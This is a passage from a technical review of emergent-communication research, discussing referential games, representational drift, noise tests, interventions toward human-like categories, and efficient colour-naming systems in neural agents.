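The researchers then showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, first with one vector as the target and then with the other. The sender's most probable symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. The researchers concluded that the sender was comparing the two vectors rather than naming the target.

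This follows because a name depends only on the thing named. Suppose the sender in the eight-object world names colours. If it sees a red circle and a red square, it sends "red" whichever is the target. Swapping the target changes the message only when the colours differ, which is the case in 16 of the 28 pairs. Now suppose the sender compares the two objects, as Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's two-symbol agents seemed to do. If every object has a slightly different brightness reading, and the sender uses A when the target's reading is higher and B when it is lower, swapping the target always changes the message. The method also works for random numbers, since one of any two readings will be higher.

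The 99 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. A sender that used 100 names equally often would also change its symbol in 99 per cent of random pairs. But Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns for vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, and a sender with two names could change its symbol in at most about half of random pairs.

Results from the earlier games suggest the same thing. Lazaridou and colleagues' agnostic sender won 99 per cent of its games with two symbols, while a sender that named only the target could have won about 75 per cent. Its symbols can't simply have meant "living" and "non-living", since those words don't distinguish a cow from a horse. A comparison such as "the target is the more animal-like of the two" would fit both the high success rate and the rough division the researchers saw.

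Later researchers disagreed about how surprising this was. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argued that agents can easily win such games by hashing, or giving images codes computed from fine visual detail, perhaps even from pixels. However, Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents received only VGG's vectors, so "low-level" can only refer to numbers in those vectors, some of which may well be related to kinds of objects. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) objected that studies with a fixed, pre-trained vision network can show how messages relate to the agents' input, but not how they relate to the agents' visual perception.

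### A penalty for drifting

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, noted that most later work on referential games had not measured this drift, and looked for it in a more recent setup. Their agents received vectors from DinoV2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. Each agent passed these vectors through a trainable linear layer and a normalisation step to form its own image representation. A separate language module in the sender then turned the representation into a message. In the main experiments, the message had at most two symbols from a vocabulary of 40.

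The researchers used 1,200 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, holding back a fifth for testing. Two features of the game matter for comparison with the earlier work. The sender saw only the target, so it couldn't base its message on how the target differed from the distractor. The distractor came from the same category as the target, so the agents did have a reason to distinguish between members of the same category.

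As training went on, the agents' representations again became more like each other and less like DinoV2's. This drift happened at all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length that the researchers tried. It also happened when they replaced DinoV2 with ResNet, an image classifier, or with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The drift was greatest with CLIP. A larger vocabulary reduced it, but longer messages did not.

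These agents also did better than chance when communicating about noise. The sender never saw the distractor, so agents can succeed on noise without directly comparing the two inputs. It is enough for the message to carry some information about the target's vector that the receiver can check the candidates against.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the two agents' RSA score correlated strongly with topographic similarity (0.84). They suggest that a receiver can more easily adopt the sender's representation if the messages have a regular structure. A change in topographic similarity might therefore reflect how far the two agents have converged, and they recommend reporting both measures. The correlation is also slightly at odds with the idea that agents agree by abandoning their input, because topographic similarity measures how well messages follow the distances among the input images.

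To stop the drift, the researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{RSA}}=(1-\text{RSA}_{sl})+(1-\text{RSA}_{si})+(1-\text{RSA}_{li})$$

Here $s$ is the sender, $l$ the receiver (the paper's "listener") and $i$ the input. The first term alone would not be enough, because in the eight-object world, agents that kept only parity would agree perfectly and make it zero. The other two terms raise these agents' penalty to 2.94. Agents that kept only brightness would have a penalty of 1.06, and agents that kept all three properties would have none.

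The penalty kept both agents close to DinoV2's similarities and to each other. Topographic similarity also rose. On COCO, the agents communicated no better or worse than before. They still beat chance on noise, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the penalty ensures communication about images instead of spurious features. The researchers acknowledge that this result is unexplained, but suggest it may be due to the agents' greater agreement on noise, where their RSA score rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

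The most demanding test used Winoground, a dataset of 400 image pairs. The captions of each pair contain the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". The agents saw only the images. Without the penalty, they did about as well on these pairs as on noise, and adding the penalty did not improve their performance.

The penalty applies to the agents' image representations, while success depends on what the sender puts into its messages. A linear layer can pass DinoV2's vectors through almost unchanged, so the agents can satisfy the penalty without learning to communicate anything new. In the eight-object world, both agents could represent colour, shape and brightness perfectly and have a penalty of zero, while the sender still used A for bright and B for dark. Given a bright red circle and a bright blue circle, the receiver would see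 the difference in colour but would have to guess which one the sender meant. When the researchers compared training with and without the penalty, they found virtually no effect on the part of the loss that rewards communication.

The rise in topographic similarity shows that the messages changed, but perhaps not in a way that helps with Winoground. Two pictures of a tree and a car may be alike overall and so get similar messages, but the receiver needs to know which object hit the other. The sender had no particular reason to communicate such relations in the COCO game. DinoV2's vectors may not represent them clearly either, in which case staying close to those vectors would not help.

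### What success on noise proves

Bouchacourt and Baroni took the noise results to suggest that their agents "haven't extracted any concept-level information". But success on noise shows only that the agents can win without concepts, not that they never use concepts when playing with photographs. A person could learn to tell two patches of television static apart by a dark corner and still recognise dogs and chairs.

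Noise is also an easy test in one respect, because two random vectors of 4,096 numbers almost always have a cosine similarity near zero, which makes them less alike than many pairs of photographs. Almost any representation that doesn't discard too much information will keep them distinct.

When the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same concepts, the best agents from the different-image game won 83 per cent of the time, and even the best from the same-image game won 72 per cent. Matching the exact input can't explain this, so the messages must have carried something that different photographs of a concept tend to share. It may have been the concept itself, a typical background, or a number in VGG's vector that happens to be high for several kinds of object. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary the concept and the background independently.

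### Rebuilding images from messages

The more recent *EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) challenges the most pessimistic interpretation, that the messages no longer reflect what the images show. It tested the messages instead of the agents' internal vectors. Omoto and Taniguchi first trained agents to find a COCO photograph among 128 candidates, using messages of eight symbols. They then trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to recreate each photograph from the sender's message, and compared the generated images with the originals for 5,000 new photographs.

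On a similarity scale based on DINOv2, images generated from the messages scored 0.247, compared with 0.022 for images from random symbols and 0.438 for images from human captions. The sender had also received DINOv2 vectors, which could favour the messages on this scale, but the order was the same with two other vision networks. With CLIP, the scores were 0.638 for messages, 0.485 for random symbols and 0.726 for captions.

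This is compatible with the drift that the RSA studies found, because similarities can change without any information being lost. If an agent in the eight-object world multiplies the brightness value by ten, every object remains just as identifiable, but the agent's RSA score with the input falls from 1 to 0.82.

Omoto and Taniguchi also looked at pairs of photographs whose messages differed by one symbol. Only about 1 per cent of all pairs met their strict threshold for visual similarity, but 18.5 per cent of the one-symbol pairs did, so similar messages were a useful sign of similar images. Omoto and Taniguchi, however, present the 81.5 per cent that failed as showing a weakness of measures based on the distance between messages.

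The messages were still fairly coarse. With 99 random distractors, the receiver found the target 96.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose the 99 most similar photographs as distractors, the same receiver, using the same messages, succeeded only 63.8 per cent of the time.

The method also does not show that the messages follow human categories, because the generator can learn any regular connection between symbols and images, including one that no English word describes. Omoto and Taniguchi note that they cannot yet tell whether the messages preserve the identity of objects, their layout or their texture. They matched symbols to COCO's 80 object categories and used the matches to decide which of two candidates resembled a photograph. This gave the right answer 68.8 per cent of the time when the candidates' messages were one symbol away from the photograph's, but only 55.3 per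 cent when they were three symbols away. Using the generated images instead gave the right answer 78 to 80 per cent of the time at every distance. The messages therefore held visual information that the categories missed, though 80 categories cover only a small part of what people can describe.

Agents may also be able to agree without a shared reward pulling them together. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, gave each agent its own fixed vision network and let the agents exchange only strings of symbols. The sender proposes a string $c^*$ for a photograph that both agents can see. The receiver compares it with its own string $c$ and accepts the proposal with probability

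$$r=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(v\mid c^*)}{p(v\mid c)}\right)$$

where $v$ stands for the receiver's own visual features. If the proposed string makes those features half as probable as the receiver's own string does, the receiver accepts it half the time. It then trains on whichever string it has kept, and the agents swap roles.

The resulting strings carried more visual information from one agent to the other than strings from agents that never accepted a proposal. The benefit depended on how similar the two vision networks were. When the networks were very different, the agents shared fewer and coarser strings, which matched the similarities in one agent's features more closely than those in the other's. The receiver judges each proposal only by its own features, so if both networks emphasise brightness over colour, this rule gives the agents no reason to prefer "red" and "blue".

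## How ties to the world change what messages pick out

Researchers often call agents' messages "grounded" when the agents use them to communicate about something they can perceive. The word covers three conditions. The agents may share a world, meaning that the messages depend on facts about an environment in which the receiver also acts. They may share features, meaning that both agents' vision systems represent this environment in similar ways. Or their reward may depend on distinctions that people also draw, so that the agents lose reward when they confuse things people call by different names.

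A shared world makes it possible to compare the objects that A covers with those that "red" covers, because both sets come from the same eight objects. But the colour, brightness and parity protocols all meet this condition, so a shared world cannot explain why agents would settle on one rather than another.

Shared features help the agents understand each other but may not help people understand the agents. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents represented images almost identically and could still communicate about noise. The RSA penalty did not improve communication about images.

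The reward has more influence over which category the agents choose. Most of the experiments below change the reward indirectly, by making some feature useless for winning, and then test what the agents signal instead. The messages move towards human categories when the remaining useful features are ones people name, and the experimenter has usually arranged this.

### From lists of attributes to pixels

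*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* compared agents that received human descriptions of objects with agents that received raw images. The descriptions covered 463 concepts, such as cat and sofa, and recorded which of 573 attributes, such as a tail or wheels, each concept had. The receiver chose among five candidates. When messages were limited to two symbols, the agents used only 31 messages for 363 training concepts but won 92 per cent of their games. With a limit of ten symbols, they used 355 messages and won 98.5 per cent, and topographic similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

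These longer messages partly followed human categories. The messages for 32 per cent of the mammals began with the same two symbols, and those for 36 per cent of the vehicles began with a different pair. However, untrained agents with random weights also produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects. Some of the structure therefore came from the human-written attribute lists and from the tendency of neural networks to treat similar inputs alike.

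The image experiments used pictures of a single object in one of eight colours and one of five shapes, with varying object locations and floor colours. The agents' vision networks started untrained, so the agents had no prior knowledge of objects. With 20 candidates, the agents won about 94 per cent of games on new images by signalling the object's horizontal position at the start of the message and its vertical position at the end. With two candidates, they won 93 per cent of games using 13 messages that did not reflect the object's attributes.

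The researchers then placed the object at different locations in the sender's and receiver's images, which made location useless. The agents switched to eight messages that mostly described colour, and accuracy fell to 86 per cent. When the researchers also reduced the colours to five and balanced them with the five shapes, the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour.

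The reward alone cannot explain this last result. A pair that signals only colour loses when the distractor shares the target's colour and the receiver guesses wrong, which happens in about $1/5 \times 1/2$, or 10 per cent, of games. The agents won 89.9 per cent of games on new images, almost exactly the predicted rate. But there were also five shapes, so a pair that signalled only shape would have done equally well.

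The vision network seems to explain why the agents favoured colour over shape. A simple classifier could identify the colour from the sender's internal representation 82 per cent of the time, but the shape only 47 per cent of the time. It could identify the object's position 89 per cent of the time, although position no longer helped the agents win. A feature can therefore be present in an agent's representation without appearing in its messages.

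The comparison between attributes and pixels is less controlled than the comparisons among the image games, because the objects and the number of candidates changed along with the input. Training on images was also unstable, and some runs never converged.

### Giving the agents different views

Changing the lighting in the eight-object world can reproduce the effect of moving the object. Suppose the lighting changes after the sender has seen the target, so that each candidate randomly looks bright or dark to the receiver. With one independently drawn distractor, a pair that signals brightness wins only half its games, while a pair that signals colour still wins 75 per cent.

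Of the 70 even protocols, six still reach 75 per cent. Two follow colour, two follow shape, and two separate red circles and blue squares from red squares and blue circles. This last split is parity again, but of colour and shape only, ignoring brightness. Changing the light has made the brightness protocol useless, but following colour still earns no more reward than following this mixture of colour and shape.

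In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, Rodríguez Luna, Ponti and colleagues (2020) varied the position, luminosity and frequency of objects in images and added a training objective that rewarded least effort. They reported that these pressures made messages less redundant and more focused on high-level conceptual information.

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare tested several kinds of altered view on small photographs from ten classes, such as cars. The sender described a target in up to five symbols, and the receiver ranked 128 candidates. To see whether the message conveyed the kind of object, the researchers computed the average rank of the candidates in the target's class. A sender that hashed the image would produce an average of about 60, since the other images of that class would be scattered at random. A perfect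 description of the class would give an average of about 7.

When the agents learned to see from scratch, they found the target 94 per cent of the time, but the average rank was 57, close to pure hashing. Adding noise to the sender's image did not improve the rank, and rotating the image improved it only to 56. Cropping, flipping and recolouring the images independently for each agent improved the rank to 42, about a third of the way from hashing to a perfect description of the class, but reduced success to 72 per cent.

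The source of the visual features also mattered. When the vision network had been trained on ImageNet's human labels, the average rank was 46 without special alterations and 38 with them. Shared features can therefore bring messages closer to human categories, at least when human labels have shaped those features.

Mihai and Hare got a similar improvement without human labels. They gave the sender a noisy, randomly rotated image and had it identify the rotation as well as play the game. Recognising an object helps in judging which way up it is. The average rank was 43 and success was again 72 per cent.

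### What the noise check found

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried altered views on a much larger scale. They used 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories, and the sender chose one of 2,048 symbols to identify a target among 128 candidates. Both agents learned to see from scratch, with separate vision networks in some runs and a shared one in others. The altered views combined random cropping, colour changes and blur.

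After the agents were trained, the researchers repeated Bouchacourt and Baroni's check by replacing the photographs with random pixels. Guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time.

| Views in training | Vision networks | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on noise | Match with labels (nMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
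| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Agents trained on identical views could communicate about noise, especially if they used the same vision network, while agents trained on altered views did no better than chance. Both agents saw the same noise during the test, so the second group could have matched pixels but had not learned a code for doing so.

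Dessì and colleagues point out that the check rules out one bad strategy but doesn't show that the agents learned a human one. They therefore measured how well the symbols matched ImageNet's labels, using normalised mutual information (nMI), which divides mutual information by the average entropy of the symbols and labels. Unlike AMI, nMI isn't corrected for chance. If a sender spread about 2,000 symbols evenly and at random over the 50,000 test images, the score would be around 0.5, because each symbol would cover only about 25 images. A score of 0.58 is therefore less impressive than it looks, although in a permutation test the match was better than chance for both pairs trained on altered views.

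A second measure showed a clearer difference. The researchers took pairs of images with the same symbol and measured how close their categories were in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. A symbol that covers both cats and dogs therefore gets partial credit. For separate networks, the average similarity rose from 0.08 with identical views to 0.18 with altered views.

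Random samples of images associated with the most frequent symbols included birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. English has no single word for these groups, but speakers can pick them out with a phrase, so they may count as human referential categories. The researchers did not test whether people could use the symbols in the game.

The choice of alterations also affects which human categories the messages can pick out. Random colour changes make exact pixel values unreliable, but they also make colour, which people name, less useful to the agents. If the researchers who altered the eight objects had randomised colour instead of brightness, they would have made the agents less likely to develop a message for "red".

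### Naming what several objects share

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) argued that a game about a single object gives agents little reason to develop general terms. A message about one red triangle may describe its colour, its shape, its exact position or all of these. Mu and Goodman therefore had the sender describe several targets at once.

In the eight-object world, suppose the targets are a bright red circle and a dark red square, and the distractors are a bright blue circle and a dark blue square. "Red" separates the two groups, but "bright" and "circle" do not, because a feature that varies among the targets, as brightness and shape do here, cannot describe them all.

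The researchers compared three games. In the reference game, all the targets were copies of one image. In the set reference game, the targets were different images that fitted one concept, and both agents saw the same images. In the concept game, each agent saw its own examples of the concept. The receiver judged each image separately, so guessing would be right half the time. One dataset contained coloured shapes, and the other contained photographs of birds, with species as the concepts.

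| Game | Shapes: accuracy on new concepts | Shapes: AMI | Birds: accuracy on new species | Birds: AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set reference | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

The agents in the reference game won most often, but their messages barely corresponded to the concepts. Their messages varied widely from one red triangle to another, while the agents in the concept game usually sent the same message.

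The AMI values in this table are not strictly comparable because the games used different concepts. For shapes, the reference game used 30 combinations of colour and shape, while the other two games drew on 312 concepts. For birds, the reference game's labels described individual birds instead of species. Mu and Goodman also tested all the agents on the same reference games, which gives a fairer comparison. For shapes, AMI was 0.04 after training on reference games, 0.43 after set reference games and 0.60 after concept games. For birds, it was 0.05, 0.14 and 0.20.

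The skill did not transfer in the other direction. Agents trained on reference games with shapes got 56 per cent right in set reference games and 50 per cent in concept games. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) reported a similar imbalance, with messages from reconstruction games generalising better than those from discrimination games.

Most of the improvement on shapes came from describing several targets, since AMI had already risen to 0.43 when both agents saw the same images. With a single target, giving the agents separate examples made messages more systematic for birds but not for shapes.

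This is the strongest evidence that changing the reward can move messages towards particular categories, but the experimenters chose those categories. The 312 concepts included "blue or rectangle" and others built with "not", which few speakers would ever need. If the concepts had been "odd" and "even" in the eight-object world, the same game would have rewarded agents for communicating parity. The bird game favours species because ornithologists had already sorted the birds that way.

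Even when whole messages follow a concept, their parts may not correspond to words. Mu and Goodman trained a model to combine the agents' messages for two simple concepts, such as "green" and "triangle", into a message for both together. For combinations the model had not seen, receivers from the concept game were right 70 per cent of the time with its messages, 84 per cent with the sender's own, and 56 per cent with messages for the most similar known concept. The model's messages worked better than those for the most similar concept, so the language had some regular structure. But the sender's usual message for a green triangle contained symbols from its message for "green" and none from its message for "triangle".

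### Distractors that belong together

In most referential games, the distractors are random, so a goat may appear beside a bicycle. In ordinary life, people more often need to distinguish a goat from a sheep. In the eight-object world, if the distractor is always one of the other three objects of the target's colour, agents that signal colour win only half their games, while agents that signal brightness win five in six.

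*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* tested more realistic distractors with concepts described by attributes. The researchers chose these distractors based on how often objects occurred together in human image captions. The agents took longer to learn than with random distractors, and objects that shared a message were less alike. With messages of up to five symbols, the median cosine similarity between such objects was 0.43 with random distractors and 0.17 with realistic ones.

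Random distractors had encouraged the agents to give similar animals the same message. With more realistic contexts, the agents had a reason to give sheep and goats different messages, as English speakers do, but no reason to avoid using the sheep's message for something that seldom appears near a sheep. The change therefore brought one distinction closer to human usage but made the groups of things that shared a message less coherent overall.

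### Agents with different vision networks

If two agents have identical vision networks, they can use any quirk of that network as a signal, which can make their code less meaningful to people. Dessì and colleagues showed this with agents that were given identical views. Giving the agents separate networks halved their success on noise, and their symbols then matched the labels better than chance.

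In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) combined networks with different architectures and training. The agents developed a shared protocol without human supervision of the messages, and a network from outside the community learned it easily. The agents could also use the protocol, to some extent, for broader and narrower categories that were not in their training. The researchers found some evidence that the messages captured high-level properties of objects.

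A code that works across different networks cannot depend on a number that only one of them computes, but it may still reflect a bias they all share. So even if a new network learns the code easily, the code may not match human words.

### Messages that guide action

People often use words to get something done, and the task determines which distinctions matter. If red objects are ripe and blue ones are not, agents that must gather ripe objects will benefit from signalling colour. If dark objects are too heavy to lift, the agents will benefit from signalling brightness.

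*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (Bogin, Geva and Berant, 2018) describes an early experiment of this kind. The sender saw a five-by-five grid of coloured blocks and a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks and taking them to a drop zone. It sent one message, and the receiver had to complete the whole task. There were up to three missions: collecting blocks, painting them and bringing them to the drop zone.

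Standard reinforcement learning worked on the simplest tasks but succeeded only 5 per cent of the time with three colours, three quantities and three missions. Bogin and colleagues thought the agents failed because the sender's messages changed too much early in training. They instead had the sender choose the message whose internal representation was closest to its representation of the goal, so similar goals tended to produce the same message from the start. The best version of this method succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

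The researchers also measured whether each symbol kept its meaning from one message to another. For each concept $c$, such as "yellow" or "two", they found $v^c$, the symbol that most strongly indicated it, and calculated

$$\text{CI}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C} p(v^c\mid c)\,p(c\mid v^c)$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of concepts. The score is 1 if every concept has its own symbol and that symbol never means anything else. In one trained language, the symbol 8 always meant blue, but the sender used 9 alone for "three blue", so blue contributed less than 1.

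With five colours and three quantities, the best average score was 0.62, compared with 0.12 for a fixed code that assigned an arbitrary message to each task. The researchers expected the score to rise when the agents had more missions, since each colour word would then be useful in more contexts, but it did not. For the version with the best task performance, the scores were 0.29 with one mission, 0.29 with two and 0.25 with three.

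Here too, the designers had defined the tasks by colour and quantity, so the agents needed these distinctions to succeed. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) left the agents more freedom in what to communicate. It put two agents in a five-by-five grid where each could see only the cells around it. In one game, each agent saw the score of one item, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. In another, they had to collect two items in the order they had appeared. At every step, each agent could send one of four symbols.

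Exchanging messages raised the agents' success rate. When both agents had seen high scores, so that neither could tell from its own item which was better, those with messages succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 40 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent if they could see each other move.

To find out what the messages encoded, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict facts about the items from each agent's symbols over an episode. They used 3,500 sequences for training and 1,500 for testing. The classifier predicted the items' positions and scores better than chance in the first game, and their positions and times of appearance in the second. The researchers concluded that the messages served as spatial references and "temporal adverbials".

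The test does not support such a specific reading. Suppose a sender in the eight-object world uses four messages, one for each combination of colour and brightness. A classifier could recover colour perfectly by learning which two messages are used for red objects, even though no single message means "red". In the foraging game, an agent starts near the items it sees, so a classifier might recover an item's position from messages that describe the agent's own position. An experimenter could test more directly what a symbol means to the partner by changing it and seeing whether the partner goes to a different place.

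The same study shows that a shared world and a shared reward don't guarantee that agents will use the same signals. Two agents trained only with each other succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time together, but only 6.5 per cent when one of them played with a copy of itself. Each had learned to understand its partner's signals without using them itself. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94.4 per cent, because each agent's messages had to work for more than one partner.

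### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Feature it makes useless | Measured effect | What stays unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists as input | Visual detail that nobody listed | Topographic similarity up to 0.26 | Which attributes the messages follow |
| Object moved between the agents' images | Location | Messages switch to colour | Whether to signal colour or shape |
| Altered views (Mihai and Hare) | Exact pixels | Average rank of the target's class improves from 57 to 42 | What else the message describes |
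| Altered views (Dessì and colleagues) | Exact pixels and, in part, colour | Accuracy on noise falls from 43% to 0.8% | Whether groups match single words |
| Several targets (Mu and Goodman) | Whatever varies among the targets | AMI rises from 0.04 to 0.43 on the same games | Which concepts the experimenter rewards |
| Separate examples as well | Details of one agent's images | AMI rises further, to 0.60 | Whether parts of messages act as words |
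| Distractors that occur together | Properties that neighbours share | Similarity within a message falls from 0.43 to 0.17 | Unrelated objects can share a message |
| Different vision networks (Mahaut and colleagues) | Quirks of one network | Newcomers learn the code easily | Biases common to all the networks |
| Missions in a grid (Bogin and colleagues) | Differences among blocks of one colour | Symbol consistency of 0.62, against 0.12 for an arbitrary code | Whether symbols keep their meaning across missions |
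| Foraging (Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues) | None in particular | A classifier recovers position, score and time above chance | What each symbol means to the partner |

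## Colour and object naming, where agents and humans can be compared directly

In most of the experiments above, agents were judged against labels supplied by researchers, such as ImageNet's categories. Colour allows a better test, because researchers can compare the agents' words with those of many human languages for the same objects. Experiments with colour have also produced the best evidence that agents can arrive at human-like categories without seeing any human words.

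The human data come from the World Color Survey, described in *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. About 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips one at a time. CIELAB, a standard measure of colour similarity, describes each colour with three numbers, chosen so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Using CIELAB makes agents and humans easier to compare, but it also gives the agents some information about human vision from the start.

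### Efficient naming

Adding colour words makes a language more precise but also more unwieldy. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argued that human languages strike a near-optimal balance between precision and simplicity. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while preserving its information about another.

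Let $X$ be the chip that the sender sees and $M$ the word it sends. The complexity of the language is $I(X;M)$, the information that the word carries about the chip. The sender's perception is imprecise, so its belief also covers similar colours. In the model, this belief is a bell curve centred on the chip in CIELAB space. Let $U$ be a colour drawn from it. Zaslavsky and colleagues call $I(U;M)$ the accuracy of the language, but "informativeness", a later name for it, avoids confusion with the share of games won. It rises as the receiver's belief after the message gets closer to the sender's. An efficient language minimises

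$$I(X;M) - \beta\, I(U;M)$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of informativeness relative to complexity. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, a single word for everything is optimal. As it grows, the optimal language divides colours into more categories.

In the eight-object world, suppose the sender perceives colour and shape perfectly but assigns only 3/4 probability to the correct brightness. The colour and brightness protocols both have a complexity of 1 bit. The colour protocol's informativeness is also 1 bit, but the brightness protocol's is only 0.19 bits because the sender is unsure of the brightness. With $\beta = 1.1$, and lower scores being better, the colour protocol scores −0.1, a single word scores 0, and the brightness protocol scores 0.79. Colour is therefore worth naming and brightness isn't. If the sender were unsure about colour instead, the result would be reversed. Shape would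 tie with colour in the original case, so efficiency alone still doesn't determine the categories.

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a workshop paper by the same researchers, compared each language with the optimal system at the best-fitting value of $\beta$. It used the generalised normalised information distance (gNID), which is 0 for identical systems. The average gNID was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for a rival model that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. All the languages were close to the theoretical limit, and small changes in $\beta$ accounted for much of the variation among them.

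### Agents that name colours

In 2005, Steels and Belpaeme studied how agents could coordinate colour categories through language. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) point out in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* that such early simulations didn't explicitly address efficiency.

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained two neural agents on a reconstruction game. The sender named a chip, and the receiver had to pick it out of the whole palette using only the word. If $d$ is the CIELAB distance between the chip and the receiver's choice, the reward was

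$$r = e^{-0.001\,d^2}$$

A choice 10 units away received a reward of 0.90, while one 50 units away received 0.08. This reward encourages agents to give similar colours the same word, as the squared-distance loss did in the reconstruction games described earlier. The agents reached a near-optimal balance between simplicity and informativeness.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a discrimination game with one distractor. The sender had 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. The researchers varied how similar the distractor could be to the target. All 60 successful pairs of agents developed systems close to the theoretical limit. The complexity of these systems ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, compared with 0.84 to 2.65 bits for the human languages in Carlsson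 and colleagues' analysis. A separate name for each chip would require about 8.4 bits if all the chips were equally likely.

The reward did not limit complexity, and more complex systems would have won more games. The researchers clustered the colours directly to build systems that never lost, but these needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits, depending on how similar the distractor could be. The best trained agents used 2.2 to 2.7 bits and won 95 to 99 per cent of games.

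The researchers attribute this simplicity largely to the discrete channel. Agents trained with REINFORCE, who send a single symbol at every step of training, developed the simplest systems. Agents trained with Gumbel-Softmax, which lets them send a blend of symbols during training, developed more complex systems, especially when the blend was smoother. The smoothest setting also made the systems clearly less efficient.

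These agents grouped similar colours, and their game rewarded them for doing so, because Chaabouni and colleagues always kept the distractor at least a minimum CIELAB distance from the target. Ben Zion and colleagues' proof that a discrimination game gives no such reward assumes that the distractor is independent of the target. In the eight-object world, agents using either the colour or the parity protocol win 75 per cent of games with independent distractors. If the distractor must differ from the target in at least two features, agents win 87.5 per cent with the colour protocol and only 62.5 per cent with the parity protocol. The reward in Chaabouni and colleagues' game therefore depends on CIELAB, which determines which colours count as similar.

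Like human categories, the agents' categories tended to be convex, meaning that a colour between two members of a category usually belongs to it too. However, according to the study's supplement, quoted by Carlsson and colleagues, the agents' categories "depart to some extent" from human ones.

### Efficient systems that no human language uses

Carlsson and colleagues showed that efficient systems are often unlike any human one. They generated 800 artificial systems by choosing three to ten colours at random as prototypes and usually giving each chip the word for a nearby prototype. All the systems were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than human languages of similar complexity. Yet 38 per cent had a gNID of more than 0.29 from the closest language in the survey. The researchers took this threshold from three examples they considered clearly unlike human systems, so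 the percentage is only a rough guide.

They then tested whether learning across generations would make the agents' naming systems more human-like. Each new sender learned from 300 colours named by the previous sender, and a new receiver learned to understand the new sender. The two agents then played Kågebäck and colleagues' game together, adjusting to each other as they played. Afterwards, the sender named colours for the next generation to learn from. The researchers ran this process for up to 250 generations, with 100 runs for each vocabulary size from three to ten words and another 100 runs with 100 words.

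The resulting systems were efficient and closer to human languages than the random systems. Their complexity stayed within the human range even when the agents started with 100 words. A further test began with the 302 efficient systems that were unlike any human language, and their average gNID from the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

Learning and communication worked better together than either did alone. Learning without communication often produced systems that were too simple, and in about 6 per cent of runs a single word covered every colour. Communication without repeated learning often produced systems more complex than any in the survey.

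Three-word systems are a useful test because human ones differ noticeably from the theoretical optimum. Most of the agents' three-word systems resembled human ones, while a smaller group resembled the optimum, so the process seems to explain something about human systems that efficiency alone does not. But it doesn't always produce a human-like system. Among the four-word systems, 7 per cent belonged to a group whose typical member had no clear word for dark colours and combined its terms in a way not found in the survey.

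The researchers also considered whether human categories might be common simply because convex categories are easy to learn. They divided the palette into vertical strips by hue, ignoring lightness. These artificial categories were at least as convex as human ones and no harder to learn, but they were much less efficient.

Carlsson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that agents can develop human-like categories without copying human words. The 302 unfamiliar systems already grouped colours by CIELAB distance, so grouping by distance cannot by itself explain why they became more human-like. However, the researchers also used human naming data to choose how often the agents saw each colour, relying on frequencies that Zaslavsky and colleagues had estimated from those data. Carlsson and colleagues say they don't yet know which features of the process are essential.

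### Rewarding the balance directly

In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had made agents' colour systems vary by adjusting the environment, for example by adding noise or choosing dissimilar distractors. They proposed training agents to balance success in the task against informativeness and complexity. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, developed the method further. The agents maximise

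$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b_S\,\|\,b_R)\big] - \lambda_C\, I(X;M)$$

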